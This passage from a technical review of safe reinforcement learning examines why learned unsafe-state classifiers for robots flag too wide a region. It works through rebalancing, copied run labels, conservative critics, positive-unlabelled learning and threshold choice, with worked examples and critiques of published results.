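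They expect false alarms to decrease with more data or shorter segments. Shorter segments clearly help. More data from the same policy shouldn't help with the door, because another 100 runs would add roughly another 60 unsafe labels and 40 safe ones. The extra data have to come from a safer policy, which their method can supply because it alternates between training the policy and collecting new runs.

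Rebalancing makes copied labels much more harmful. If only five of 100 runs are unsafe, the unweighted classifier correctly treats the door as safe. With k = 19, the five unsafe labels weigh as much as the 95 safe ones, which puts the door on the threshold. A safe spot that the robot crossed in three of the five unsafe runs and 30 of the 95 safe ones has weighted counts of 57 unsafe to 30 safe, so the classifier flags it. With balanced weights, the classifier flags any state that appears in a larger share of unsafe runs than of safe ones, even if the state is unrelated to the hazard.

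Chirra and colleagues found the same effect in their experiments, though it was weaker than in these examples. They plotted the learned cost against the true cost in two navigation tasks. With feedback on every state, the two closely agreed. With one label per run, the learned cost was slightly too high. In another task with one label per run, they thought the overestimate was larger, so they raised the cost limit by a constant to compensate. This increased the reward, and larger constants worked better. But the constant needs tuning, and if it exceeds the unknown overestimate, a policy that keeps the learned cost within the raised limit may still exceed the true limit.

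Reward alone is a poor indicator of this kind of excess width. In that second task, the method's mean reward was 65% of the reward from the best run with known costs. In two tasks where a robot pushes an object, it was 45% and 50%, but copied labels couldn't be the cause there because the evaluator had labelled every step. Comparing a mean with a best run also exaggerates all of these gaps.

#### A higher threshold as protection

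*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) avoids having to decide which states are definitely safe. Its classifier compares state-action pairs from runs that end unsafe with those from all runs. The probability that a pair leads to a violation is its frequency in unsafe runs divided by its frequency in all runs, multiplied by the share of runs that are unsafe. At the workshop door, this is the share of runs that end in a violation.

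They flag a pair only if the probability exceeds 0.9, so a few unsafe runs aren't enough to flag the door. To relate the threshold to the width, they assume that the risk along an unsafe run of *H* steps rises in a straight line from p₀ to 1. With a threshold η, the run enters the flagged region after about

$$T=\frac{\eta-p_0}{1-p_0}\,H$$

steps. For a run of 200 steps that starts with a risk of 20%, a threshold of 0.9 flags the last 25 steps, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the last 125. They offer no evidence for the straight line, and in a robot that slips suddenly the risk would probably jump instead.

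Their algorithm also departs from their definition. Under the definition in the text, every pair in an unsafe run is a positive example, but the algorithm stores only the pair at which the violation occurs, which leaves out the harmless early steps. Anyone who reimplements the method from the text could therefore get a much wider region than the published algorithm produces.

The algorithm may also preserve false alarms, because it ends a run when the predicted risk of the next step is above the threshold and doesn't add that step to the record of ordinary experience. The robot therefore collects no evidence from the flagged states that could correct a wrong prediction, although evidence from neighbouring states may still lower the score. Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, with three runs each, and compared reward with the number of violations. They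 report neither precision nor recall, so the results don't show how many safe states the method wrongly flagged as unsafe.

#### Disagreement with an expert

Comparing the agent with an expert can also produce too many unsafe labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried labelling a state as a possible blind spot whenever the expert's action in a demonstration differed from the one the agent would have chosen. But two different actions can both be acceptable, so some of these labels are wrong, and more are wrong when the expert accepts a wider range of actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that this noise can make the agent overly conservative.

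In one experiment, an agent had to fly a simulated bird between pipes and could get help from the expert in states that the classifier flagged. The standard for acceptable actions was lenient, so most actions met it.

| Source of the unsafe labels | How often the agent asked for help | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier, agent never asks | 0% | −316 |
| Demonstrations, every disagreement counts | 23% | −186 |
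| Demonstrations, expert reviews each disagreement | 5% | −373 |
| Expert watches the agent and corrects it | 14% | −125 |

Corrections led to fewer requests for help and a better reward than disagreement labels did, so some of the extra requests under disagreement labels were probably unnecessary. Surprisingly, after a review removed the incorrect labels, the agent did worse than with no classifier. The demonstrations showed only low, careful flight, with no examples from the dangerous heights. After the review, the classifier treated the starting states as safe, and the agent flew up without asking for help. The false alarms had made up for the missing data by making the agent ask. An engineer who removes false labels should therefore check recall afterwards on states that the agent itself visits.

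To test whether copied labels made the region too wide, the engineer can sample flagged states from early in unsafe runs and check in simulation, or with a reviewer, whether they are unsafe. For disagreement labels, the engineer can do the same with flagged states where the agent and expert disagreed. If copied labels made the region too wide, it should also shrink when the evaluator labels shorter segments.

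### Assigning the cost to individual steps

A model can learn from whole-run labels without copying them to every state. Chirra and colleagues, like Low and Kumar, start from a product of per-step scores. One low score is enough to mark a run as unsafe, so every score in a safe run has to be close to 1. For a safe run of 200 steps to get a 90% probability of being safe, its scores have to average about 0.9995. The door appears in safe runs as well as unsafe ones, so its score has to be high, and the low scores fall on steps that only unsafe runs contain.

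Chirra and colleagues replaced the product because it is hard to train with long segments. If all 200 scores in a segment start at 0.9, their product is less than one billionth, which makes the training signal unstable. The replacement treats each state separately, which makes training stable but also means it can flag the door.

Low and Kumar keep the product. Their network keeps a summary of the run so far and estimates how much each new step lowers the probability that the run is safe. Before using it, they train it on existing recordings until it classifies about 95% of them correctly. They test their method on 12 simulated tasks, with eight training runs per task and an allowed cost of 25. For four of the tasks, the table compares their method with Chirra and colleagues' method and with an agent that receives the true costs.

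| Task | True costs: reward / cost | Labels copied to states: reward / cost | Product of scores: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

On PointCircle1 and Ant, copied labels led to costs far below the limit and lower rewards, which is what a region that is too wide would cause. The other two tasks don't fit this explanation. On CarCircle1, the average cost was above the limit and varied greatly between training runs. On Walker2d, the agent almost never incurred a cost, yet it earned a higher reward than with the product of scores. A low cost is therefore only weak evidence that the region is too wide. The product of scores kept the average cost within the limit on all 12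 tasks, even though Low and Kumar didn't give it the limit, which Chirra and colleagues' method did receive.

Low and Kumar also checked which steps in a run the model assigns cost to. In long stretches without any true cost, the inferred cost was much lower than the average for the run. The largest inferred costs came in the five steps after the accumulated true cost passed 25. This fits the labels, which change at that point, but it means the inferred costs don't reliably show where the hazards are. A step on the oil may get a small cost early in a run, while an identical step that uses up the budget may get a large one. An engineer who turned these scores into a fixed flagged region could therefore miss parts of the oil.

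*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to recordings that nobody can extend or relabel. A supervisor stops each run at its first unsafe step. A network reads the run step by step and predicts whether it will end unsafe, and each step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the predictions are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the changes are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.5. Because the run ended unsafe, the method adds the missing 0.1 to the last step so that the costs sum to 1.

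The new costs allow the same policies as the original stop signals because the total for every run stays the same. Gelo and colleagues prove this even for a network that predicts badly. But the proof only covers totals, and a bad network can still put the cost on the wrong steps.

The tests used simulated highway driving and a robot arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard, with 5,000 recorded runs for each. One comparison method used only the stop signal. Another used a two-part classifier, and one part learned from copied labels because it predicted whether a state and action appear in any unsafe run. Redistributing the cost reduced violations to roughly a fifth. On the highway, the reward didn't differ significantly from that of an agent that ignored safety, but with so few training runs, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate loss.

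The experiments measured violations and reward, not the width of the region. Maps of the learned cost on the highway show high values extending backwards along the paths the car took towards other vehicles. Some of that area is probably part of the backward reachable tube, where the car can no longer avoid getting too close. The rest would be excess width, but the maps don't show the boundary between the two. With a strict cost limit, the car kept very large distances and left the highway, which suggests that at least the strict setting was too cautious.

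Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds steps that tend to precede violations, whether or not those steps cause the violations, and that recordings with too many unsafe runs could make the policy overly conservative. A harmless doorway that mostly unsafe runs pass through would therefore still get a high cost. Assigning cost to steps solves the problem for a doorway that all runs pass through, but this one can get a low cost only if the data include safe runs that pass through it.

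Inaccurate labels increased violations less with their method than with the stop signal alone or the two-part classifier. In one test they moved the stop signal by up to 15 steps in either direction, and in another they reversed the safety label of a random 20% of runs.

### Critics trained to overestimate the danger

Sometimes the excess width is deliberate. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a safety critic that overestimates the probability of failure, so that an agent makes fewer dangerous mistakes while it is still learning. Let *D* be the recorded experience, π the current policy, and *y* the ordinary training target, which combines the observed outcome with the critic's estimate for the next step. The critic *Q* minimises

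$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The squared term fits the critic to the recorded outcomes. The term in brackets lowers the estimate for recorded actions and raises it for actions the current policy would choose. The number α sets the strength of this effect.

Solving the problem for a critic that stores a separate value for each state and action shows where the pessimism goes. If β(a|s) is the share of recorded visits to state *s* in which the agent took action *a*, and ȳ is the average target there, one update gives

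$$Q(s,a)=\bar y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

The critic adds no extra risk to an action that the policy chooses as often as it appears in the record. If the policy chooses a sharp left turn half the time in some state, but the turn makes up only a tenth of the recorded actions there, the critic with α = 0.1 adds 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4, so a true risk of 5% becomes 45%. The critic underestimates the risk of an action that the policy chooses less often than it appears in the record. It therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but not for every action.

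The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the difference between the allowed failure rate and the recent failure rate. With γ = 0.99, an allowed rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002, so even a small overestimate can rule out a safe action.

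The argument for this design is that the robot may break during exploration if the critic underestimates a danger, but only loses some time if the critic overestimates one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the failure probability after each policy update, in which the overestimate acts as a safety margin that offsets other errors. They tested the method on simulated navigation, block pushing and four-legged walking. It had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. The results come from four random seeds, and quite a few failures remained even when the allowed rate was zero, because the critic is inaccurate at the start.

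The pessimism should fade as the agent tries more actions and the record comes to resemble its policy, but the record includes only actions the agent has carried out. If the critic rejects the left turn every time, the turn stays rare in the record and its estimate stays high. A region that is wide for good reasons early in training may therefore not shrink by itself.

#### Concentrating the pessimism

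*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that conservative critics often inflate or flatten the estimated cost over wide areas, which gives the policy little guidance on which direction reduces the cost. The paper's critic measures its uncertainty about each state-action pair by how strongly that pair would change its parameters, and applies more pessimism where the uncertainty is high. It doubles the pessimism where the predicted cost is above average. It also estimates costs for the most uncertain pairs from nearby pairs whose costs it predicts with confidence.

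The critics' predicted cost maps were compared with the true cost map in a navigation task to see how well the critics represent hazards. Lower values are better.

| Error in the cost map | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-based critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and steepness of the slopes | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and unsafe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
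| Sharpness of hazard boundaries | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

The conservative critic had the worst slopes and the most diffuse boundaries, which supports the claim that its estimates spread too far. It also had the best contrast between safe and unsafe areas, so its map wasn't uniformly inflated. Bethell and colleagues highlight an 83% reduction in slope error relative to the ordinary critic. The reduction is about 95% relative to the conservative critic, which they set out to improve. None of these measures counts flagged states, so the size ratio is unknown.

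The results for complete agents give less support to the idea that conservative critics lose reward. The conservative critic earned a higher reward than the ordinary critic in four of six tasks and had a lower cost in only two. The uncertainty-based critic seems better overall than the conservative one, with a lower cost in five tasks and a higher reward in four. But many of these differences are small compared with the spread of the results. The advertised reduction of about 40% in violations matches a comparison on a single task with an agent that had no safety constraint.

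To detect deliberate pessimism, an engineer can group held-out state-action pairs by predicted failure probability and compare each group's predictions with how often failure followed under the same policy. Rebalancing multiplies the predicted odds of failure by roughly the same factor everywhere, but the kind of pessimism Bharadhwaj and colleagues use raises the estimate mainly for actions that the policy takes often and that are rare in the data. The engineer should therefore make the comparison separately for actions that are common and rare in the data. Retraining with α = 0, which removes the pessimism, shows how much of the unsafe region depends on it. If the robot is still exploring, the engineer may well decide to keep the pessimism.

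### Telling the causes apart

The tester can start by mapping the false alarms. Rims of even width around all the hazards suggest extra weight or a blurred edge, while isolated patches suggest gaps in coverage. A flagged starting area suggests copied labels. The tester should also mark the backward reachable tube on the map, because alarms inside it may be correct.

Several causes often act together, and the order in which an engineer removes them can change how important each one seems. In the example with five unsafe runs out of 100, either resetting the weight to k = 1 or labelling individual steps would stop the door from being flagged as unsafe. An engineer who changed only the weight would conclude that it was the whole problem. A safer approach is to train all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new labels, and compare the regions they flag on the same test states.

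| Cause | Sign in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring against the hazard when the classifier has learned the tube | False alarms lie on the approach to hazards and reach further at high speed | Score against both the hazard and the tube |
| Missing input | Safe and unsafe test states have nearly the same inputs | Add the input, such as speed, and retrain |
| Gaps in coverage | Flagged patches contain few or no training visits | Visit the patches, add the new states and retrain |
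| Extra weight on unsafe examples | Hazards have rims, and states with scores near 50% are unsafe far less than half the time | Retrain with k = 1 and see whether the boundary moves with ln k |
| Whole-run labels copied to every state | The flagged region includes the start and other places that most runs share | Label shorter segments, or review flagged states from early in unsafe runs |
| Disagreement with an expert counted as unsafe | Flags cluster where several actions are acceptable | Have the expert review a sample of disagreements, then check recall again |
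| Deliberate pessimism | Predicted failure rates exceed actual ones, mostly for actions that are rare in the record | Retrain with α = 0 and compare predictions with outcomes |

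## Changing which states the classifier learns from

If the training data makes the learned unsafe region too wide, an engineer can often narrow it without changing the classifier. Adding safe states where the data lacks them is a sensible first step, because it removes false alarms without requiring any new failures.

### Filling gaps in the safe data

Suppose the workshop floor has 100 cells of one square metre, and the robot has recorded 40,000 safe states, 90% of them in the main aisle. The engineer wants to train on about 4,000 states, and can draw them at random or set a quota of 50 per cell.

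| Part of the floor | Cells | Recorded states per cell | Per cell in a random sample of 4,000 | Per cell with the quota | Missing per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 10 | 3,600 | 360 | 50 | 0 |
| Other open floor | 70 | 55 | 5.5 | 50 | 0 |
| Behind the shelves | 15 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Never visited | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

With random sampling, each of the 15 cells behind the shelves has a 35% chance of contributing no states, so about five of them would look as if the robot had never been there. The quota needs only slightly more states (4,150) and includes every cell the robot has visited. Tortoioli's fixed sample from each square of the floor was a quota of this kind.

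The quota also shows where to collect more data. In total, the cells are 850 states short of their quotas. Copying the ten states behind the shelves five times would fill their quota, but wouldn't show that any new spot is safe. A robot that records 20 states a second can collect 850 in less than a minute. Several short passes through each cell are better than one long stop, because neighbouring states are nearly identical. Somebody should first inspect the five unvisited cells, since one may contain a real hazard.

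In simulation, the engineer can start runs in the cells that lack data. Ju and colleagues vary the starting pose, speed and joint positions of their four-legged robot at every reset. They also add five other kinds of random variation, such as sensor noise and delayed actions, so their results don't isolate the effect of varied starts.

Quotas require many more states when the cells have to cover more than position. With five speed bands and eight headings, the 100 cells become 4,000, and a quota of 50 states per cell requires 200,000 states. It is better to divide only the variables that affect safety, and to use wide bands for speed.

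More runs of the same kind may not help. Quessy and colleagues trained a simulated robot that controls its acceleration on different numbers of demonstrations, but it learned a reliable policy only after they deleted failed runs from the training data. To get more varied data, they also let an agent practise without a task reward, then sorted its behaviours into those that reached the goal and those that violated the constraint. This easily produced plenty of data, but they found it hard to balance quantity against quality. The approach needs a simulator or a robot that can survive violations.

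#### Thinning without raising the risk

Cutting the aisle data from 3,600 states per cell to 50 can widen the flagged region if the cut removes only safe states. Suppose one aisle cell also contains 4 unsafe states because the robot occasionally slips there for reasons the classifier can't observe. The true risk in that cell is about 0.11%. If the engineer keeps 50 safe states and all 4 unsafe ones, the apparent risk rises to 4/54, or 7.4%, and a classifier with a 5% threshold flags the cell.

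Thinning safe states and failures equally avoids this, but would probably delete all four failures. It is better to keep the failures and weight each by 1/72, the fraction of safe states kept in that cell. The apparent risk is then 0.11% again, and the aisle no longer dominates training.

### Treating unvisited states as unlabelled

When the only labels come from safe demonstrations, positive-unlabelled learning can train the classifier without assuming that every undemonstrated state is unsafe. The demonstrations are the positive examples, so "positive" here means safe. The unlabelled examples come from a policy optimised for reward in simulation, so they include both safe and unsafe states.

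Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, first train a classifier to distinguish demonstrated states from the policy's states. They then lower its threshold to allow for safe states among the policy's data. Let *f* be the share of all safe training states that come from demonstrations. If every safe state is equally likely to be a demonstrated one, then

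$$P(\text{demonstrated}\mid s)=f\cdot P(\text{safe}\mid s),$$

so a state is more likely safe than unsafe when its score exceeds 0.5*f*.

With 1,000 demonstrated states and 1,000 states from the policy, of which 600 are safe, *f* is 1,000/1,600, or 0.625, and the threshold is 0.31. A shortcut with 10 demonstrated states and 20 from the policy scores 0.33, so it is accepted. A classifier that treats all the policy's states as unsafe and keeps a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. But if the technician seldom uses the shortcut and it has only 2 demonstrated states, it scores 0.09 and still counts as unsafe. The correction therefore fails where the demonstrations are most uneven.

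The share *f* is also hard to know. Peng and Billard's training gives demonstrations and policy data equal total weight, so *f* can't be below 0.5 and the formula can't produce a threshold below 0.25. They treated *f* as a setting to tune and used thresholds of 0.2 in two tasks and 0.3 in the third.

They also repeat an earlier comparison on a simulated running robot, which shows how much the threshold matters. An ordinary classifier and an established constraint-learning method had about the same intersection over union (IoU), but the robot trained with the ordinary classifier earned less reward. This classifier gave a score of 0.5 to states that both the robot and the expert visited, so the robot kept incurring cost in safe states and the penalty kept growing. With a threshold of 0.2, the reward rose to match the other method's.

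#### Choosing reliable unsafe examples

A second method doesn't require the demonstrations and the policy to cover safe ground in similar proportions. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, repeat these steps:

1. Train a policy to earn reward outside the currently flagged region, and run it from the starting point of each demonstration.
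2. Keep the runs that earn more than the matching demonstration, with an allowance for an imperfect expert. Each of these runs probably breaks the constraint somewhere, but nobody knows at which step.
3. Measure the distance from each state in these runs to the nearest demonstrated states. If it exceeds a threshold, treat the state as reliably unsafe.
4. Add the state from each run that is closest to the ones already selected, in case the true boundary is nearer to the demonstrations than the threshold allows.
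5. Train the classifier on the demonstrated states and all the selected unsafe states, including those from earlier rounds.

The classifier does not train on states that are neither demonstrated nor selected. This keeps it from learning that safe states near a demonstration are unsafe, as an ordinary classifier would whenever the policy visits them. If the distance threshold were zero, nearly every undemonstrated state would again count as unsafe.

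Peng and Billard tested the method on a robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders. They used ten demonstrations and compared two ways of controlling the arm: reinforcement learning, and a formula that bends a straight path around the flagged region. Their averages over 15 runs give these size ratios and limits on IoU:

| | Reinforcement learning | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
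| Recall on the unsafe class | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Precision on the unsafe class | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Size ratio | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| IoU | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Highest IoU possible at that size | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Steps that violated the true constraint | 0.47% | 0.15% |

The flagged region is at least about twice as large as the cylinders, even though the arm almost never hits them. Peng and Billard measured overlap on points spread evenly through the space, so these ratios compare volumes. With the bent path, nearly all of the remaining error comes from the region being too wide. Positive-unlabelled learning reduces one cause of excess width, but it doesn't guarantee a region of the right size. Peng and Billard give no precision for the older methods on this task, so the table doesn't show how much narrower their region is than the ones those methods learn.

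The distance rule may explain much of the excess. The threshold in this task was 0.03, and most of the three-dimensional space is farther than that from all ten demonstrations. A run that passes through a cylinder also crosses safe space before and after it, and those safe states become unsafe examples if no demonstration came within the threshold. The algorithm never removes a selected state from its memory, so these mistakes can persist.

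Peng and Billard acknowledge that performance depends strongly on the distance threshold. For a simulated running robot with 18 state variables, they set the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were unsafe. An engineer with even a few dozen true labels should use them to set the threshold instead.

Results were better on a constraint with a simpler shape, a limit on the arm's velocity in each direction. With 30 demonstrations, the method had a mean IoU of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the established method. Only 3.5% of steps broke the limit, compared with 28.1%. The difference in violations is more convincing than the difference in IoU, because the established method's IoU varied a lot between the eight runs (standard deviation 0.26).

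More demonstrations can't fully replace runs from the policy. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that a learner needs a minimum number of unlabelled examples no matter how many positive ones it has. In its bounds, halving the permitted error quadruples that minimum.

### Keeping old failures available

Ju and colleagues store unsafe examples separately to stop the classifier from forgetting old hazards as failures become rarer. This doesn't narrow an overly wide unsafe region, and a carelessly chosen mixing ratio can make the region much too wide.

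They keep safe and unsafe examples in two buffers and fill each training batch with a fixed share from each. Only 20% of a batch is safe, so a batch of 100 has 20 safe examples and 80 unsafe ones at every stage of training. If *p* is the share of unsafe states in fresh data, this multiplies the odds that a state is unsafe by

$$k=\frac{0.8}{0.2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The batch never changes, but *k* grows as the robot gets safer. The table shows this for the round hazard from the discussion of rebalancing, with a radius of 0.3 m and an edge blur of 0.03 m, assuming that each buffer remains representative of its class.

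| Unsafe share of fresh data | *k* | A score of 0.5 means a true risk of | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76 | 1.3% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 396 | 0.25% | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 3,996 | 0.025% | 3.3 |

The flagged region therefore keeps growing around a hazard that hasn't changed. Keeping *k* at 19 requires batches that are 50% unsafe when *p* is 5%, but only 16% when it is 1% and 1.9% when it is 0.1%. At 1.9%, a batch of 100 would contain about two failures, which may be too few to prevent forgetting. The engineer can instead leave the batch at 80% unsafe, so that the classifier still trains often on old failures, and reduce the weight of each unsafe example in the loss as *p* falls, so that those failures move its boundary less.

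Old labels can also become wrong, because a trained robot may be able to recover from a state in which an untrained one fell. As long as that state stays in the unsafe buffer, the classifier keeps learning that it is unsafe. Rerunning a sample of old failures in simulation with the current policy would show which of their labels are out of date.

Ju and colleagues tried no other mixing ratio, so the ratio's effect on false alarms is unknown. They compared their critic with *SafeFall*, a fall predictor that labels data differently. Under random pushes on flat ground, their critic wrongly predicted failure in 7.4% of cases, against 1.6% for *SafeFall*, and missed failures in 8.0%, against 16.8%. More false alarms and fewer missed failures are what one would expect from a batch with mostly unsafe examples, but the two predictors differ in other ways too. The reported accuracy of about 62% for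 both predictors is also too low to be consistent with these error rates.

An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning With Imperfect Safety Constraints* (Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter, 2022), also used two separate buffers, to train an estimator of unsafe states that a faulty safety monitor misses. It reports 37% fewer violations on an inverted pendulum but doesn't specify the baseline. Ro, Lüttgen and Wolter want the estimator to cover all the truly unsafe states, which they name as an open problem, so a learned unsafe region that is somewhat too wide would be acceptable to them.

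### Relabelling selected safe examples

Ordinary rebalancing gives every unsafe example the same extra weight, which expands the unsafe region wherever its boundary is blurred. Ayotunde and colleagues try to add unsafe labels only where they are most plausible. Their method is meant to correct an unsafe region that is too small because failures are rare, so it should not be the first choice when the region is already too wide.

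They treat a drone's erratic movement as a sign of danger. For each short window of flight, they calculate the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the heading and three position coordinates. A small neural network, trained on windows annotated by experts, turns these 16 numbers into an uncertainty score. The score measures how irregular the drone's movement is, not how unsure the classifier is.

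The next step compares each safe window with the other safe windows. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds their mean. The method changes the label from safe to unsafe with probability

$$\max\big(\tanh(z-\tau),\,0\big),$$

where τ is a threshold. With τ = 3, a window at *z* = 3 keeps its label, one at *z* = 3.5 changes with a probability of 46%, and one at *z* = 4 with a probability of 76%. A new classifier then trains on the original recordings with the altered labels. Only the training labels change, so the test still measures performance against the truth.

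At this threshold, the method relabelled an average of 1,450 safe windows as unsafe. The training data originally had only about 800 unsafe windows, so most of the examples now labelled unsafe were officially safe. In effect, the method adds a margin around obstacles, because the relabelled windows were close to the official 1.5 m limit for an unsafe window. The drone came within an average of 1.90 m of an obstacle in these windows, compared with 10.93 m in the other safe ones.

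These are the average results on the drone data over 30 training runs, with size ratios calculated from the averages:

| Training method | Precision | Recall | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, original labels | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Same classifier, uncertainty score as an extra input | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Best other type of classifier by F1 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Artificial unsafe windows between real ones (SMOTE) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
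| Random removal of safe windows until the classes are equal | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.35 |
| Uncertainty-guided relabelling | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.03 |

The results with the original labels support the view that the rarity of unsafe states alone makes the learned unsafe region too small. With those labels, the classifier missed half the unsafe windows, and the total number it flagged was only 57% of the number that were truly unsafe. Removing safe windows at random made the classifier flag too many windows, yet it still missed four in ten of the unsafe ones. Relabelling brought the number of flagged windows close to the number that were truly unsafe and improved recall far more than random removal did, but it lowered precision by 8 percentage points.

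The expert annotations gave the method extra information, and on the drone data they agreed closely with the safety labels (a correlation of 0.885). That doesn't fully explain the gain, because giving the classifier the same uncertainty scores as an extra input barely helped. The comparison with class weighting is less useful because the weights Ayotunde and colleagues chose on the drone data were nearly equal for the two classes, so that baseline did almost no rebalancing.

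The gain also depends on τ. F1 was 0.80 at τ = 3, but 0.76 at 2.5 and 0.68 at 3.5. At τ = 4, only about 13 windows changed their label, and recall fell back to 0.53.

Relabelling doesn't necessarily narrow the learned unsafe region, as the results on the four-legged robot in the forest show. Unsafe windows made up 24% of its training data, and before relabelling the classifier flagged about 1.8 times as many test windows as were unsafe. Relabelling improved the classifier, raising precision from 0.37 to 0.41 and recall from 0.67 to 0.78, but the ratio of flagged to unsafe windows rose slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9.

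### Collecting examples where they tell most

New labels are most useful where the classifier is likely to be wrong. When the edge of a region is uncertain, those states are near the current boundary, so the engineer picks states with scores close to the threshold, gets their true labels from simulation or a reviewer, and retrains the classifier.

Suppose the edge of a hazard lies in a 1 m stretch of corridor between a position known to be safe and one known to be unsafe. Four evenly spaced tests narrow the uncertainty to 20 cm. If the engineer tests the midpoint each time and discards the half that can't contain the edge, four tests narrow it to about 6 cm. This works only if the labels are reliable, since one wrong label sends all later tests to the wrong half. On an open floor, the engineer also has to repeat the search at many points along the edge.

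Boundary queries can quickly shrink an overly wide margin around the unsafe region, but they are a poor way to find hazards that the classifier confidently marks as safe, because the scores there are far from the threshold. They also take many rounds to clear the middle of a large flagged patch. The engineer should therefore reserve some queries for randomly chosen states, including states deep inside the flagged region.

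Peng and Billard's repeated policy training has a similar effect. They expect each new policy to produce runs mostly around the boundary of the current flagged region, and argue that this makes the boundary more accurate than one large batch of runs would, but they don't measure the difference. Their runs also lack true labels, so visiting a state near the boundary doesn't reveal whether it is unsafe, and they have to label it with the distance rule.

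Searching for failures in simulation also finds hazards that random runs miss. Uesato and colleagues' search for a humanoid's rare falls shows how much time this can save. Ayotunde and colleagues generated their drone flights with *Surrealist*, which places obstacles in the drone's path and keeps adjusting their size, position and orientation until the collision-avoidance system has trouble finding a safe route.

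The search produced 1,498 flights lasting almost 54 hours. Judging by the ratios in the three parts of the dataset, only about 3% of the windows were unsafe, because even a difficult flight is safe most of the time. Ayotunde and colleagues didn't train a classifier on randomly generated flights, so it's unknown whether the search improved precision or recall. If the learned unsafe region is too wide, the safe flights close to obstacles may be more useful than the unsafe ones, because the classifier can learn from them how near a drone can get without being unsafe.

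### Which scores need correcting

Any of these changes can alter the proportion of unsafe states in the training data, but that doesn't always distort the classifier's scores. If the engineer selects states only by inputs that the classifier also receives, and keeps the selected examples whether they are safe or unsafe, the risk at each state stays the same, so a flexible classifier can still learn the right scores. The scores need correcting if the selection depends on the label or changes it.

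| Change to the data | Training prevalence | Scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas or thinning that treat both labels equally | May rise or fall | No correction needed |
| Thinning of safe states only | Rises, by a different factor in each cell | Too high unless unsafe states get matching weights |
| Positive-unlabelled learning with a lower threshold | Depends on how many policy states the engineer adds | Divide by *f* to estimate the probability of being safe |
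| Positive-unlabelled learning with selected unsafe states | Depends on the distance threshold | Not probabilities of a hazard until true labels are available to calibrate them |
| Two buffers with a fixed ratio | Set by the ratio | Odds too high by the factor *k* |
| Uncertainty-guided relabelling | Rises, mostly near hazards | Need calibration on data with the original labels |
| Boundary queries, with every answer kept | Usually rises | No correction needed |
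| Failure search, with only the failures kept | Rises | Too high, because the safe outcomes are missing |

A failure search can distort the classifier's scores even if the engineer keeps every run. The drone classifier receives heading and position but not the locations of the obstacles. *Surrealist* puts obstacles where they cause trouble, so the same heading and position carry a higher risk in these flights than in ordinary ones. To use the scores as probabilities in normal operation, the engineer would need to calibrate them on ordinary flights.

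## Setting error costs, probabilities and the threshold

The flagged region consists of the inputs that a classifier scores above a chosen threshold, so lowering the threshold widens the region. An engineer who knows how serious each type of error is and can trust the scores can therefore set the width deliberately.

### From error costs to a threshold

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost *c*, and let correct answers cost nothing. At a state with risk *p*, flagging costs 1 − *p* on average and not flagging costs *cp*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

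$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+c} .$$

The threshold is 50% for *c* = 1, 5% for *c* = 19 and 1% for *c* = 99. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general rule in which correct decisions can also have a cost. This matters for a robot because a detour takes time whether or not the flagged patch is slippery. If the detour takes 1 minute and a slip loses 20 minutes, flagging always takes 1 minute and not flagging loses 20*p* minutes on average, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The right value of *c* is then 19 rather than 20, because a miss saves the minute the detour would have taken.

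The difference is small here, but it grows when the detour is long compared with the damage. Elkan found this kind of mistake in a cost table published with a well-known dataset of loan applicants. The table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

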